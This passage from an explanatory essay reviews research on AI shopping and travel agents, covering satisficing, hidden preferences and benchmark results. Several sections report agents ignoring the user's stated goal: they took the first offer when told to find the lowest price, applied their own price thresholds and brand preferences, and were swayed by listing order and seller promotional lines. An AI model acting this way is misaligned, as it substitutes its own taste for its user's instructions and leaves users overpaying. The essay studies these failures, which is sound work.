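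GPT-5 plays the traveller, using 108 personas that differ in tone, how quickly they reveal their conditions and how carefully they check the agent's suggestions. The traveller explicitly asks for the best option rather than an acceptable one, such as the cheapest trip or the one with the most features from a wish list.

The leading models met every hard constraint in 70 to 90% of the tasks but found a near-best plan, one in the top 5 or 10% of all feasible plans, in only 20 to 60%. In five repeat runs, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the top 5% in about 34% of tasks and the top 20% in about 53%. Picking feasible plans at random would reach the top 5% in only 5% of tasks, so the model was selecting for better plans.

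Qin and colleagues attribute the gap to too little exploration, because models that found more offers were more likely to find a top plan. That is only a correlation, and stronger models may both search more and reason better. Errors in tool calls were too rare to explain the gap. The Claude 4.6 models made them in about 0.5% of calls or fewer, and GPT-5 in about 1.5%.

A comparison within one model is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely made more than 30 different searches for a task, and when it did, its results got worse. This may be because hard tasks need more searches, but the model also seemed to struggle with large amounts of information. When Qin and colleagues let the same model write and run Python code, it often made more than 30 searches without its results getting worse. The share of its plans in the top 10% rose from 57% to 66%. A short program can try every date in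 August, so the model doesn't have to keep track of hundreds of offers itself.

One request shows how few options an agent may check. A traveller wanted the cheapest five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone at any time in August, for at most $2,200. GPT-5 checked which days were weekdays to look for lower fares, and tried departures in early, mid and late August. Claude Sonnet 4 tried only August 5 and August 12, without giving a reason, and then proposed hotel nights that didn't match the flights. Even if the hotel nights had matched, checking two dates could not establish that the trip was the cheapest in August.

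Suspicious travellers, who told the agent to look again but gave it no new information, did not get significantly better plans. Travellers who revealed their conditions over more messages got worse plans. This suggests that agents may handle unstated tolerances poorly, since a person may mention that she hates landing at night only after the agent has proposed a flight that lands at night.

Human reviewers found factual errors in 6.1% of a sample of the simulated traveller's replies, and such errors may have caused some of the agents' failures. But misstated conditions would also have lowered feasibility, which was high.

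### Enough information and still not the best

An agent can miss the best option because it never saw that option, or because it had the facts but didn't work out the answer. Xu, Wang and Meng (2026), in *AlgoWorlds*, separated these causes with newer models. They built 240 puzzles of ten types, such as assigning delivery jobs to vehicles, each with a single best answer that they computed exactly. The agent gets its facts from tools, and each call uses part of a budget that is large enough to learn everything it needs but too small to call every tool. The agent then commits to one decision.

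Xu and colleagues also recorded whether each run had collected enough facts to determine the best answer. The last column of the table counts only the runs that had.

| Model | Met all constraints | Found the best answer | Had enough information | Found the best answer when it had enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 39% | 82% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 38% | 90% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 32% | 86% | 34% |
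| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 26% | 80% | 29% |
| GLM 5.2 | 65% | 25% | 83% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 16% | 80% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 49% | 5% | 38% | 3% |

Having enough information made little difference. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly worse in runs where it had enough information than it did overall, possibly because the researchers' lists of sufficient facts don't cover every way of reaching the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol still submitted a feasible but inferior decision in 56% of the runs where it had enough information.

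One routing puzzle included transfer costs in the objective. GPT-5.6 Sol found a route with less travel time than the best one, but high transfer costs made its total 63% higher. An agent that buys flight A for its price similarly does well on one part of the objective but badly overall.

These scores probably understate how well the models shop, partly because a near miss counts as a failure. On a softer scale, where the best answer scores 100 and a reference decision that is only feasible scores 0, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 75, so its misses averaged about 60. Results also varied widely by type of puzzle. Four of the seven models always solved the type most like filling a shopping basket, in which the agent picks a set of tickets that covers each requirement exactly once at the lowest price. In five other types, no model got more than 10% right. The agents also couldn't run code, although running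 code had helped in COMPASS.

The results are more relevant to an agent planning a trip whose parts depend on each other than to one comparing four flights to Lisbon, which is an easier task. For example, a cheaper flight can require an extra hotel night, and a cheaper hotel can require a hire car.

### Taking the first offer

The assistants in *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's simulated market, were told to find the lowest price but mostly accepted the first proposal. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 did so least often, but with contractors it still accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

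Most models contacted only a few businesses whether they saw three search results or a hundred. According to Microsoft's summary of *Magentic Marketplace*, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception and contacted over a hundred businesses, but its customers' total gain still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350.

The researchers describe the assistants as satisficing by taking the first acceptable offer. The assistants could have done this, because each knew its customer's requirements and the average price of the items she wanted. But some of the results don't fit this description, such as the 65% fall in the gains of Claude Sonnet 4's customers when their assistants saw more search results. The researchers had set the value of a successful purchase at twice the average price, so a customer who paid the average price gained an amount equal to that price. To reduce this gain by 65% through price alone,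 her assistant would have had to pay 65% more than average.

It seems more likely that many purchases lacked something the customer required, or never went through. Microsoft reports that the model frequently contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. A satisficer that used her requirements as its thresholds would have rejected those offers and kept looking.

The same assistants did much better when the market gave them only the three best matches for each request, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. An assistant that stops early loses little when every option on the list is good. Simon made the same point about an organism and its surroundings.

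### The agent's own taste

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a hotel room in New York for up to $300 a night with a review score of at least 8. Dozens of rooms may qualify, and her request doesn't rank them, but the agent still has to book one. If it books the cheapest, it assumes she cares more about saving money, and if it books the one with the best reviews, it assumes she cares more about quality. If it books the first on the list, it leaves the choice to whoever sorted the list. If it picks at random, it assumes that price and quality don't matter among the rooms that qualify.

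When several options meet the user's requirements and the user hasn't stated an objective, the agent's taste, meaning the weights that best predict its choices, determines which one it buys. A stricter request leaves fewer options, but the agent's taste still determines the choice unless only one remains.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) measured this preference in 28 models from eight providers. Each model made 3,600 bookings from a pool of 179 real New York hotels, choosing between two hotels in half of the bookings and among three in the other half. The prompt was to book a room for one night and included no information about the guest. A hotel's price, room type and cancellation terms changed each time it appeared, and every task ran twice, with the hotels in a different order the second time.

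Kireyev then fitted a choice model to the bookings between two hotels. The probability that a model books hotel A instead of hotel B is

Pr(A) = σ(c + f(p_A) − f(p_B) + γ · (x_A − x_B))

Here p is the price and f(p) is its effect on the choice. The list x contains the other attributes, such as stars and review score, and γ contains their weights. The constant c is the effect of being listed first. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a probability, so a total of zero means an even chance.

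Five models chose the first listing between 88 and 100% of the time. A site could largely determine what these models choose by changing the order of its listings. All five are small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so a large company is unlikely to build a shopping service on them. Size doesn't fully explain this behavior, because some smaller models did compare the hotels.

The other 23 models had tastes that Kireyev could estimate, and they differed widely. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Even among the models that chose most decisively, the average ran from $247 to $346. The ratio of the weight on review score to the weight on price shows how much extra a model would pay for one more point on the ten-point review scale. At a room rate of $250, the amounts include:

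| Model | Extra paid per night for one more review point |
|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $68 |
| GPT-5.4 | $107 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $222 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $500 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,071 |

Suppose the traveller with the $300 limit has two qualifying rooms that differ only in price and score. One costs $250 and has a score of 8.0, and the other costs $300 and has a score of 8.2. Using the version of f behind these dollar figures, and ignoring the effect of being listed first, GPT-5.4 would book the cheaper room about two times in three, while GPT-5.4 Nano would more often book the more expensive one. If the company behind her agent switched to the smaller model to save on computing, the traveller would start paying more for hotels without changing her request.

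More capable models chose more consistently, but capability didn't predict whether they leaned towards price or quality. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), an overview of research on AI models as consumers, cites a similar finding that smaller and older models had less consistent preferences in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to wait longer for a discount. A more capable model will therefore apply its preferences more reliably, but those preferences won't necessarily be closer to the user's.

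AI models may give hotel review scores more weight than people do. Published studies of real hotel guests and hotel prices put the value of one review point between nothing and about $61 a night. All 20 models with reliable estimates valued it more highly, with a median of $269. The comparison is rough because Kireyev didn't test people on the same tasks, and the earlier studies measured somewhat different things. The dollar amounts also depend on the prompt. When Phi-4 Mini had to reason in writing before it answered, its figure fell from $1,020 to $147. Working agents usually reason first, and the ranking of the models mostly stayed the same under such changes, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the amounts.

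Models can also favour certain brands without being asked to. Eleven of the 23 models favoured all five of the large hotel chains in the study over comparable independent hotels, and seven still did once Kireyev accounted for the neighbourhood.

An agent that has been told about its user may still choose differently from her. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) watched 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had AI agents repeat the tasks in the role of each person. The agents were good at predicting whether the person would buy anything, but only about 2% of the agent-person pairs chose the same product. That figure exaggerates the mismatch, because Amazon sells so many similar products that two people with identical tastes would often choose different ones.

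### Order, stars and a line of praise

An agent's choice also depends on things the seller or the shop controls. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between two similar products on a shopping site in more than 80,000 trials. They varied the order of the products, and in some trials they added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of the pages. Thirty people made the same kind of choice. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being picked.

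| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Added line, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 5 | 9 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 62 | 25 | 76 | 53 |
| o3 | 13 | 78 | 15 | 83 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 65 | 30 | 93 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | 47 | 33 | 20 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 89 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The human figures are imprecise because they come from only 30 people, and none of those in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the models' responses are still several times larger than the largest human response.

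The pattern looks a lot like lexicographic choice. Many of the models chose by rating when ratings differed and by price when ratings were equal. When prices were equal too, a line of advertising could decide the choice. In a separate test, large gaps in price or rating had little more influence than small ones. A lexicographic chooser can't make the trade that leads the Lisbon traveller to flight C, because that requires judging that $22 is a small amount to pay for avoiding a stop.

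Cherep and colleagues also gave six of the models a one-line description of the user. When it said that she was on a tight budget, the models largely ignored every attribute except price, an effect the researchers compare to a switch. If a traveller says she would like to keep the cost down, an agent might therefore consider only price, whereas a human assistant would treat this as a preference and still avoid a 19-hour trip.

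Allouah and colleagues ran randomized tests in their mock shop, which displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and varied prices, ratings and badges independently to measure each effect separately. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose products on the right. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, placing a product in the top row raised its chance of being chosen as much as cutting its price roughly in half.

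Badges and ratings moved the agents too. For a product with a 10% chance of selection:

- an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised the chance to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to between 8 and 9%.
- an extra tenth of a star raised it to between 15 and 20%.

Some of these responses are reasonable, since a rating contains information about quality and a shop's endorsement might too. Position can also be informative if the site puts its best items at the top, as in Ma's model. But the order in these tests was random, so position contained no information about quality. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly reduced the bias, and it persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted its bias from the bottom row to the top.

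Sellers can exploit such habits by rewording their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite the description of one product in each category, without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on which model was buying. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a mousepad's share by almost 22 points.

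*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), a follow-up study, measured this kind of influence in money. It added a sentence of promotion to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is what the sentence is worth to the seller. The sentences' values ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price across six of the cases tested, even though all six looked equally strong when prices were equal, with the model choosing the promoted product at least 95% of the time. With the strongest sentence, a seller of $100 headphones could charge about $121 and still win half the sales.

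One of the most valuable sentences described a product by the 9 out of 10 buyers who keep it, while the rival's page mentioned the 1 out of 10 who return it, so the sentence added no information. Claims about popularity are harder to judge. An agent that pays extra for headphones because 10,000 customers chose them may be making a sensible inference if the claim is true.

Buecheler and colleagues also warn that the average result in this kind of test can mislead. If a model always takes the first product, and the promoted product is listed first half the time, the model will choose the promoted product exactly half the time. It will look like a careful shopper that ignores advertising, even though it isn't comparing the products at all.

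The name on an item can also affect an agent's choice. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) studied agents that search the web and gather their own options. It compared items that met a request equally well, then swapped the names of their sources without changing the content, to isolate the effect of the name. An agent that favours a source can pass over the provider whose item fits the request, and would then be acting on another preference the shopper never expressed.

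### Settling by policy and settling by failure

Suppose two agents buy the same flight to Lisbon. The first knows what the traveller would accept, so it goes down the list and buys the first flight that qualifies. The second tries to find the cheapest flight, but it opens only two listings, misreads or forgets the rest, and buys the cheaper of the two. Only the first agent satisficed, because it stopped by design when a flight met her thresholds, while the second tried to maximize and failed.

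A single purchase can't tell them apart, but changes to the task can:

- **Put a bad flight at the top.** An agent that settles by policy skips a 30-hour trip with three stops. An agent that takes the first listing buys it.
- **Change the traveller's limits.** If she will accept only flights of eight hours or less, an agent that uses her thresholds moves on from B to C. An agent that stops after two listings doesn't.
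- **Ask for the best.** An agent that had chosen to settle should now search the whole list. If it keeps returning second-rate flights, it was probably never choosing to stop.

Most of the evidence suggests that agents fail to pick the best option. Travellers in COMPASS asked for the best option and often didn't get it. Agents in *AlgoWorlds* fell short even when they had the facts they needed. Five models in *PriceBench* followed the order of the listings instead of applying any standard.

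The assistants in Microsoft's market are harder to judge, because many of the first offers they accepted were probably fine. But they were told to find the lowest price, so an assistant that stopped at an acceptable price replaced its customer's goal with its own standard.

A model can also apply a threshold that the user never set. In *PriceBench*, price had almost no effect on which rooms Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B booked up to about $200 a night, but above that they increasingly avoided more expensive rooms. This looks like satisficing on price, except that the guest never mentioned $200, and the limit would have been the same for a student and a banker. Kireyev found the threshold in the models' bookings, and it presumably came from their training.

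An agent that settles because its search failed occasionally helps the user. If it overlooks flight A, it can't book it, so a careless search for the cheapest flight may give the traveller a better trip than a careful one. This benefit is unreliable, since the same carelessness could land her on D for $389. It is also likely to become rarer. Code already helps agents search more thoroughly, and as their searches improve, they will choose A more often when asked for the cheapest flight. Any protection from overshooting will then have to come from deliberate limits.

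The high feasibility rates suggest that agents, at least the stronger models, could satisfice well if their designers wanted them to, because they are good at checking options against conditions they know. Given the traveller's three limits, such an agent could probably go down a list and stop at the first option that meets them all. But her request contained only one of those limits, and it gave the price as $400.

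## Learning tolerances the user has not stated

The traveller wrote $400 when her limit was $300, and she didn't mention long trips or night landings. An agent can look for such limits in her past purchases, her own past searches, and what she says about the flights it shows her. Records of purchases and searches are plentiful, but they reflect her impatience as well as her tastes. Conversation can clarify more, but people often discover a limit only when they see an option that breaks it.

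### What a purchase can tell

To infer a threshold from a purchase, an agent needs a model of how thresholds lead to purchases. Sandorf and colleagues built one for a shopper who examines options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. The chance that an option clears her threshold is

q = 1/(1 + exp(τ − βx))

Here x is the list of the option's attributes, β contains the weight the shopper gives to each, βx is the option's value to her, and τ is her threshold. An option whose value equals the threshold has an even chance of clearing it, and the chance rises towards 100% as the value goes up. The model uses probabilities because a researcher can't see everything that affects the shopper's opinion of an option, or exactly where her threshold lies.

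She buys the option in position j if it clears the threshold and every earlier option failed:

P(j) = qⱼ × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qⱼ₋₁)

Suppose the list contains only flights B and C. C costs $22 more but saves the traveller a stop that she would pay $40 to avoid, so it is worth $18 more to her. Let $18 be one unit of value, with her threshold at 0, B at 1 and C at 2. The probability of clearing the threshold is then 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, for B and 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, for C. If B comes first, she buys it 73% of the time. She goes on to C in the other 27% of cases and accepts it in 88% of those, so she buys C 24% of the time.

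| Order of the list | Buys B | Buys C | Accepts neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then C | 73% | 24% | 3% |
| C, then B | 9% | 88% | 3% |

The order makes no difference to a maximizer who compares both flights. With the same amount of randomness, the standard choice model predicts that she buys C 73% of the time and B 27%.

Suppose an agent knows only that the traveller once bought C. A maximizer buys C 73% of the time, and a satisficer buys it 56% of the time if either order is equally likely, so the purchase is only weak evidence that she maximizes. But if the agent knows that B was at the top and she bought B, satisficing is a much better explanation, because a satisficer buys B in that case 73% of the time and a maximizer only 27%.

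Ignoring the order also distorts what the agent learns about her tastes. Averaged over the two orders, the satisficing traveller buys C 56% of the time and B 41%. An agent that assumed she was a maximizer would infer from those figures that C is worth only about $6 more to her than B. It would then estimate that avoiding a stop is worth $28 to her instead of $40, and on some later trip it would book her a connection she would have paid to avoid.

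Very low and very high thresholds are hard to estimate. If every option clears the threshold, the shopper takes the first one, and the agent learns only that her threshold is below it. If nothing clears it, Sandorf and colleagues assume that she falls back on another rule, such as taking the best option, the last one or none, and her choice then reflects that rule. In their simulations, they generally estimated the threshold best with five or six options. With fewer, there was less chance that one would qualify, and with many more, one almost always did.

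They also tried the model on people. In January 2020 they asked people in the UK to choose among wines that differed in price, grape, country and four other attributes. Three groups saw three, six or nine bottles at once. A fourth group, of 424 people, uncovered up to nine bottles one at a time and could stop whenever they liked, so the researchers knew the viewing order. In more than a quarter of this group's choices, the person picked the bottle they had just uncovered while others were still hidden, as a satisficer would. In about 30%, the person chose to buy nothing without uncovering any bottles. These choices are harder to interpret because some people may not have wanted wine.

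Once the models also accounted for each bottle's position, adding a threshold noticeably improved the predictions only in the group whose viewing order was known, and even there the gain was small. An online shop usually knows the order of its listings, but not whether a customer read them from the top.

The model is also limited as a way to learn one person's tolerances because it estimates a single threshold for everybody. It applies that threshold to an option's overall value, so a big enough discount could make even flight A acceptable. Sandorf and colleagues describe a 2018 model by González-Valdés and Ortúzar that suits her better, in which an option is satisfactory only if all its attributes are satisfactory. But an agent would have to estimate a separate limit for price, duration, landing time and anything else she cares about, perhaps from three or four bookings a year.

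### Separating taste from patience

Travel websites also log the pages people open, the filters they set and the point at which they leave. Three studies of hotel searches used such logs to estimate what people liked and how burdensome they found searching. All three had to distinguish people who stopped early because they were pleased with what they had found from those who were just unwilling to keep searching.

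In *Estimating Demand in Search Markets*, Koulayev (2009) studied people who looked for Chicago hotels on the travel comparison site Kayak in May 2007. He used the 1,081 searches in which people sorted the hotels by price and then looked at one or two pages of 15 hotels. People viewed the second page in only 267 of these searches. Because hotel prices change from day to day, some people saw better offers on the first page than others did, so Koulayev could compare how people decided whether to continue after seeing different offers. Someone who leaves after a poor first page probably finds searching burdensome. His main estimate is that the median person would give up about $38 in expected savings to avoid studying another page, or about $2.50 per hotel.

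Kayak sends its users elsewhere to book, so Koulayev had to treat a click as a choice. In *Search Less, Find More?*, Ghose, Ipeirotis and Li (2012) used actual bookings and about a million search sessions from the travel agency Travelocity. They reasoned that taste and search effort both affect which hotels people look at, but only taste affects which of those hotels they book. The bookings therefore helped them estimate taste, and the amount of searching that taste couldn't explain helped them estimate the effort. On average, they estimated, the effort of looking at another page was equivalent to paying $39.15, and the effort of looking one position further down the same page was equivalent to paying $6.24.

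Chen and Yao (2016), in *Sequential Search with Refinement*, studied 495 people who booked a hotel in Budapest, Cancun, Manhattan or Paris through an American travel site in October 2009. They chose the number of days left before the trip and the hotel's position on the page as factors that can make a search harder without making the hotel better or worse. Opening the listing at the top of the page cost the average person the equivalent of $4.85 when the trip was a month away and $20.70 the day before.

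With these two variables, the model correctly predicted 68% of bookings by people whose data it hadn't been fitted to, compared with 42% without them. But the method assumes that people who book late want the same things as people who book early. Koulayev suspected otherwise and treated booking more than a week ahead as a possible sign of a leisure traveller. If late bookers are more often on business, some of the difference between $4.85 and $20.70 could reflect who they are rather than how rushed they feel.

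The dollar amounts also depend on the models. Koulayev thought $38 was a lot for comparing 15 hotels. He suggested that the figure partly reflected his assumptions about how much tastes vary, and that some people who seemed to give up may have resumed their search later.

### What filters and sorting add

A filter is the closest thing in these logs to a stated tolerance, because hiding every hotel below four stars sets a threshold, while sorting by price suggests an objective. In Chen and Yao's data, 282 of the 495 people used at least one of the seven most popular tools. These tools sorted hotels by price or guest rating, hid those below three, four or five stars, or combined a star limit with sorting by price. Chen and Yao also treated the choice of tool as evidence of taste in their model, since a person who cares most about price gains most from having the cheap hotels at the top.

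A filter can make a shopper's limit look stricter than it is. Someone may ask for four stars just to shorten the list, and would happily stay in an excellent three-star hotel that the filter hides. If she removes the filter when only two hotels are left, four stars was probably a preference, but if she changes her dates instead, it was probably a real limit.

Sorting also distorts estimates of how much people care about price. The people Koulayev studied had sorted hotels from cheapest to most expensive, so they mostly saw cheap ones far from the city centre. A standard model that used only the hotels each person had seen implied that they cared a great deal about price. It predicted that one inexpensive motel would lose 2.2% of its clicks if it raised its price by 1%. When Koulayev also accounted for some people turning the page to see more expensive hotels, his main estimate of that loss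 fell to 0.4%. Ghose and colleagues likewise estimated that people cared less about price when the model included how they searched.

An agent that looks only at bookings could make the same mistake with the traveller's price limit. If she always sorts by price and picks from the first page, her bookings will be cheap whether or not she would have paid more for a nonstop flight, so the agent also needs a record of the other flights she saw.

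Even with such records, learning about people in general is much easier than learning about one person. Koulayev's model was hardly better at predicting who would turn the page than a guess that everybody had the same 25% chance. Chen and Yao's sample contains only people who booked, so it leaves out anyone who rejected every hotel they saw, although those rejections would be very informative about thresholds. In Koulayev's sample, 715 of the 1,081 people clicked on nothing. Some of them presumably found every hotel unacceptable, but others may have phoned a hotel directly or given up on the trip.

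### A tired shopper's standards

Chen and Yao's figures show roughly how far impatience alone could shift the limit an agent infers. Take the earlier buyer whose quotes ranged from $200 to $400, and suppose getting each quote takes her as much effort as opening a hotel listing did in their study. A month before the trip, when that effort is equivalent to $4.85 per quote, she should hold out for a fare below $244. The day before, when it is equivalent to $20.70, she should accept any fare below $291.

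Her tastes are the same on both days, just as the students' tastes stayed the same when harder arithmetic led them to settle for smaller sums. But an agent that had seen only the late booking might record $291 as the fare she is content with and use it a month before her next trip, when she would have held out for $244.

Refusals are better evidence of a person's tolerances than acceptances. A person can accept a mediocre flight just to be finished, but refusing one means more searching, which is harder the more tired she is. If the traveller sees flight A, a 19-hour trip that lands at two in the morning, at the top of the list the night before she leaves and keeps scrolling, she almost certainly doesn't want it. If she buys a $290 ticket that same night, the agent should conclude only that she preferred paying $290 to looking further. It can record the fare as one she has accepted and still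 look for something cheaper next time.

The agent could also give less weight to bookings made in a hurry. It would need to know how long before departure she booked, how many options she looked at and perhaps whether she was on her phone. The travel site logs most of this, but another company's agent may have only the receipt in her email.

Handing the search to an agent also stops producing this evidence. The traveller no longer scrolls past options herself, so her search history gets a little more out of date with each trip. The agent then has to rely on how she responds to what it shows her.

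### Reacting to examples

In the 1990s, designers of recommender systems used critiquing, among other methods, to learn tolerances that users had not stated. The program shows an example, the user says what is wrong with it, and the program uses the complaint to find a better one. Entree, which Robin Burke, Kristian Hammond and Benjamin Young built for visitors to Chicago in 1996, recommended a restaurant and offered buttons to ask for one that was "nicer", "quieter" or less expensive. A year later, Greg Linden, Steve Hanks and Neal Lesh applied the same approach to flights in their Automated Travel Assistant. It showed several quite different flights, including extremes such as the cheapest, and revised its estimate of the user's preferences after each comment.

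Critiquing works because people find it easier to object to a flight than to describe their limits in advance. Suppose an agent shows the traveller flight D, and she asks for something cheaper. It shows her A, and she says 19 hours is too long and she doesn't want to land in the middle of the night. It then shows her B and C together, and she says both are acceptable but she prefers C.

The agent has learned that she accepts an 11-hour trip, refuses a 19-hour one, and would rather pay $22 than make a stop. A price of $268 is fine, and $389 may be too much, although she asked for something cheaper and didn't quite refuse it. The agent still doesn't know her exact limits of 12 hours and $300, but that matters only if a flight falls between what she has accepted and what she has objected to. No flight on this list takes between 11 and 19 hours, so the agent would choose the same one whether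 her limit was 12 hours or 15.

The choice of examples affects what the user thinks to mention. In 2006 Paolo Viappiani, Boi Faltings and Pearl Pu proposed adding options that would look best only if the user had a preference she hadn't stated. For someone who has asked only for the cheapest flight, C is such an option, because it becomes the best once she says she dislikes stops. In their tests, these suggestions led people to state more preferences and improved their chance of finding the item they liked most by up to 78%.

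Examples can also mislead an agent. After seeing flight A, the traveller may call B "fine" because it is much better than A, and the agent could conclude that she generally tolerates 11-hour trips. Showing B beside C reduces this problem because she can compare B with a good flight.

### Preferences that appear during the conversation

Entree's users could complain only about things the designers had provided a button for. An agent built on a language model can understand any complaint and ask its own questions, but tests from 2026 suggest that agents still use the answers poorly.

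*ACCORD* (2026) is a set of 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks in which an AI model plays the user. The designers gave these users four kinds of preference:

- Some the user has from the start but doesn't mention until the agent asks, such as a shoe size.
- Some are soft. A user who would like protein powder without genetically modified ingredients is still 4/10 satisfied if the agent buys another kind.
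- Some are unachievable, and the user has a fallback. She asks for strawberry flavour, which isn't available, and will settle for vanilla.
- Some appear only when the agent mentions a relevant fact. A runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates decides that she wants them after the agent describes a shoe that has one.

A fallback value is a tolerance in the sense used so far. In one of the travel tasks, the user wants an upgrade to business class for less than $150 but will settle for $200. An agent that asks about her budget will hear $150, the price she hopes to pay. To learn the $200 limit, it has to find out that no upgrade costs less than $150, tell her so, and ask again. The Lisbon traveller did the opposite and stated a ceiling $100 above her real limit, so the agent can't assume that people's real limits are higher than the ones they state.

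Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models the researchers tested, satisfied all of the user's preferences less than 30% of the time. The models could handle preferences that users had merely left out, but every model had the most trouble with preferences that were unachievable or that appeared during the conversation. The researchers also tried prompting the models to consider, before each step, what they didn't yet know about the user and whether to ask. This neither improved the results nor changed the models' behaviour much.

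That last result makes sense for preferences the user hasn't formed yet, because asking about her wishes can't reveal them. The agent has to give her facts instead, such as that a flight involves changing airports. The travel tasks may exaggerate the harm of failing to do so. Their designers wrote each of these late preferences to separate the right option from its closest competitors, whereas a real traveller would often have picked the same flight anyway.

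*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tests whether agents can combine requirements from several sources. Its 662 tasks use real Amazon products and reviews, and each has about ten requirements. On average, six are in the user's request, some of them only implied. Two more are in a profile that the agent has to open, and the agent learns the other two only if it asks the right question. It can make up to 100 tool calls and ask up to ten questions before it recommends one product. A task counts as solved if the agent finds the intended product or one that meets every requirement. The last three columns show how often the recommended products met the requirements from each source.

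| Model | Tasks solved | In the request | In the profile | Revealed by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% | 81% | 73% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 88% | 70% | 71% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46% | 80% | 63% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 86% | 59% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 37% | 84% | 57% | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini | 32% | 82% | 57% | 60% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20% | 69% | 43% | 45% |

Almost every model opened the profile, so the lower scores in that column come mainly from failing to use the profile's contents. The models also solved fewer tasks when the request hinted at more requirements. They solved 52% on average with at most one implied requirement, but 27% with three or more. Adding explicitly stated requirements did not have this effect.

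The models differed in how often they asked questions. GPT-5.4 asked one in every task, usually almost immediately, while Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 searched first and asked in only 10 to 20% of tasks. Yet Opus's recommendations met 69% of the requirements that only a question could reveal, nearly as many as GPT-5.4's. Most of the time, Opus met those requirements without being told about them, because a product that meets the user's other requirements will often meet these too. For example, an agent that doesn't know the traveller dislikes night landings will still usually book her a flight that lands by day. The scores in the last column therefore measure learning less well than they seem to.

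Du and colleagues scripted the user's answers, so a question containing certain keywords always gets the same reply. This makes the results repeatable, but it sometimes penalizes a sensible question. In a check of 651 well-aimed questions, 24 failed to produce the answer. *ShopSimulator*, another 2026 test that they discuss, instead has a simulated user with personal preferences, and the agent has to ask for whatever is missing. People annotated its tasks by hand, which is expensive. A simulated user can respond to questions nobody anticipated, but its answers can vary between runs, which makes it harder to tell whether the agent or the user caused a failure.

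Newer models were available by late 2026 and may do better. Most requirements in Du and colleagues' tasks are simple matches, such as a black case, and relatively few are limits on a scale. Neither test measures how well an agent can find the point between 11 and 19 hours at which a real person would refuse a flight.

### When an old limit no longer fits

A tolerance that the agent has learned correctly may still be wrong for the next trip, because the same person can travel as a tourist one month and on business another. Ghose and colleagues found that sorting by price made searching easier for tourists and families but harder for business travellers and couples on romantic trips. This fits their earlier finding that tourists are the most sensitive to price, while business and romantic travellers are less so. The evidence is indirect because the researchers estimated the purposes of trips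 from hotel reviewers' profiles and didn't know why each person was searching.

Koulayev's results are less clear. In his main model, people who stayed over a weekend were about half as sensitive to price as others. In another version, which allowed for two groups with different search costs, the difference almost disappeared.

Who pays can matter as much as the purpose. If the traveller's employer buys her next ticket to Lisbon, she may no longer care whether it costs $300 or $390, but she may refuse an 11-hour trip she would have accepted to save her own money. An agent that applied her old limits would be too strict about price and too lenient about time. If it learned instead from trips her employer paid for, it would overspend on her holidays.

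Limits also depend on what is available. If fares to Lisbon start at $350 in August, a fixed limit of $300 would reject every flight. The agent could instead store the limit as a percentage above the usual fare, so that it rises with the market. That would be right if the user thinks $300 is a fair price for the route, but not if it is all she can afford. The agent can't tell which is true from bookings in a single season.

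Sandorf and colleagues kept the threshold fixed to make their model simple. They point out that when a person's estimated threshold rises, she may have become harder to please, or she may have stopped satisficing and started comparing everything. The agent should raise its limits in the first case, but in the second it should leave them unchanged and search for longer.

These studies can't show how quickly one person's limits change. Koulayev's data came from anonymous visitors, so he had to treat each search as a different person's. Chen and Yao had one booking from each person, and the wine drinkers made about nine choices each in a single survey. An agent that serves the same traveller for years could collect the missing evidence, provided it stores each limit with the circumstances it came from. A note that she refused $389 for an October holiday she was paying for herself would be useful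 when she plans another such holiday. Because the note records the circumstances, the agent could also tell that it has very little evidence about what she would accept on a work trip.

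## When the agent should ask before buying

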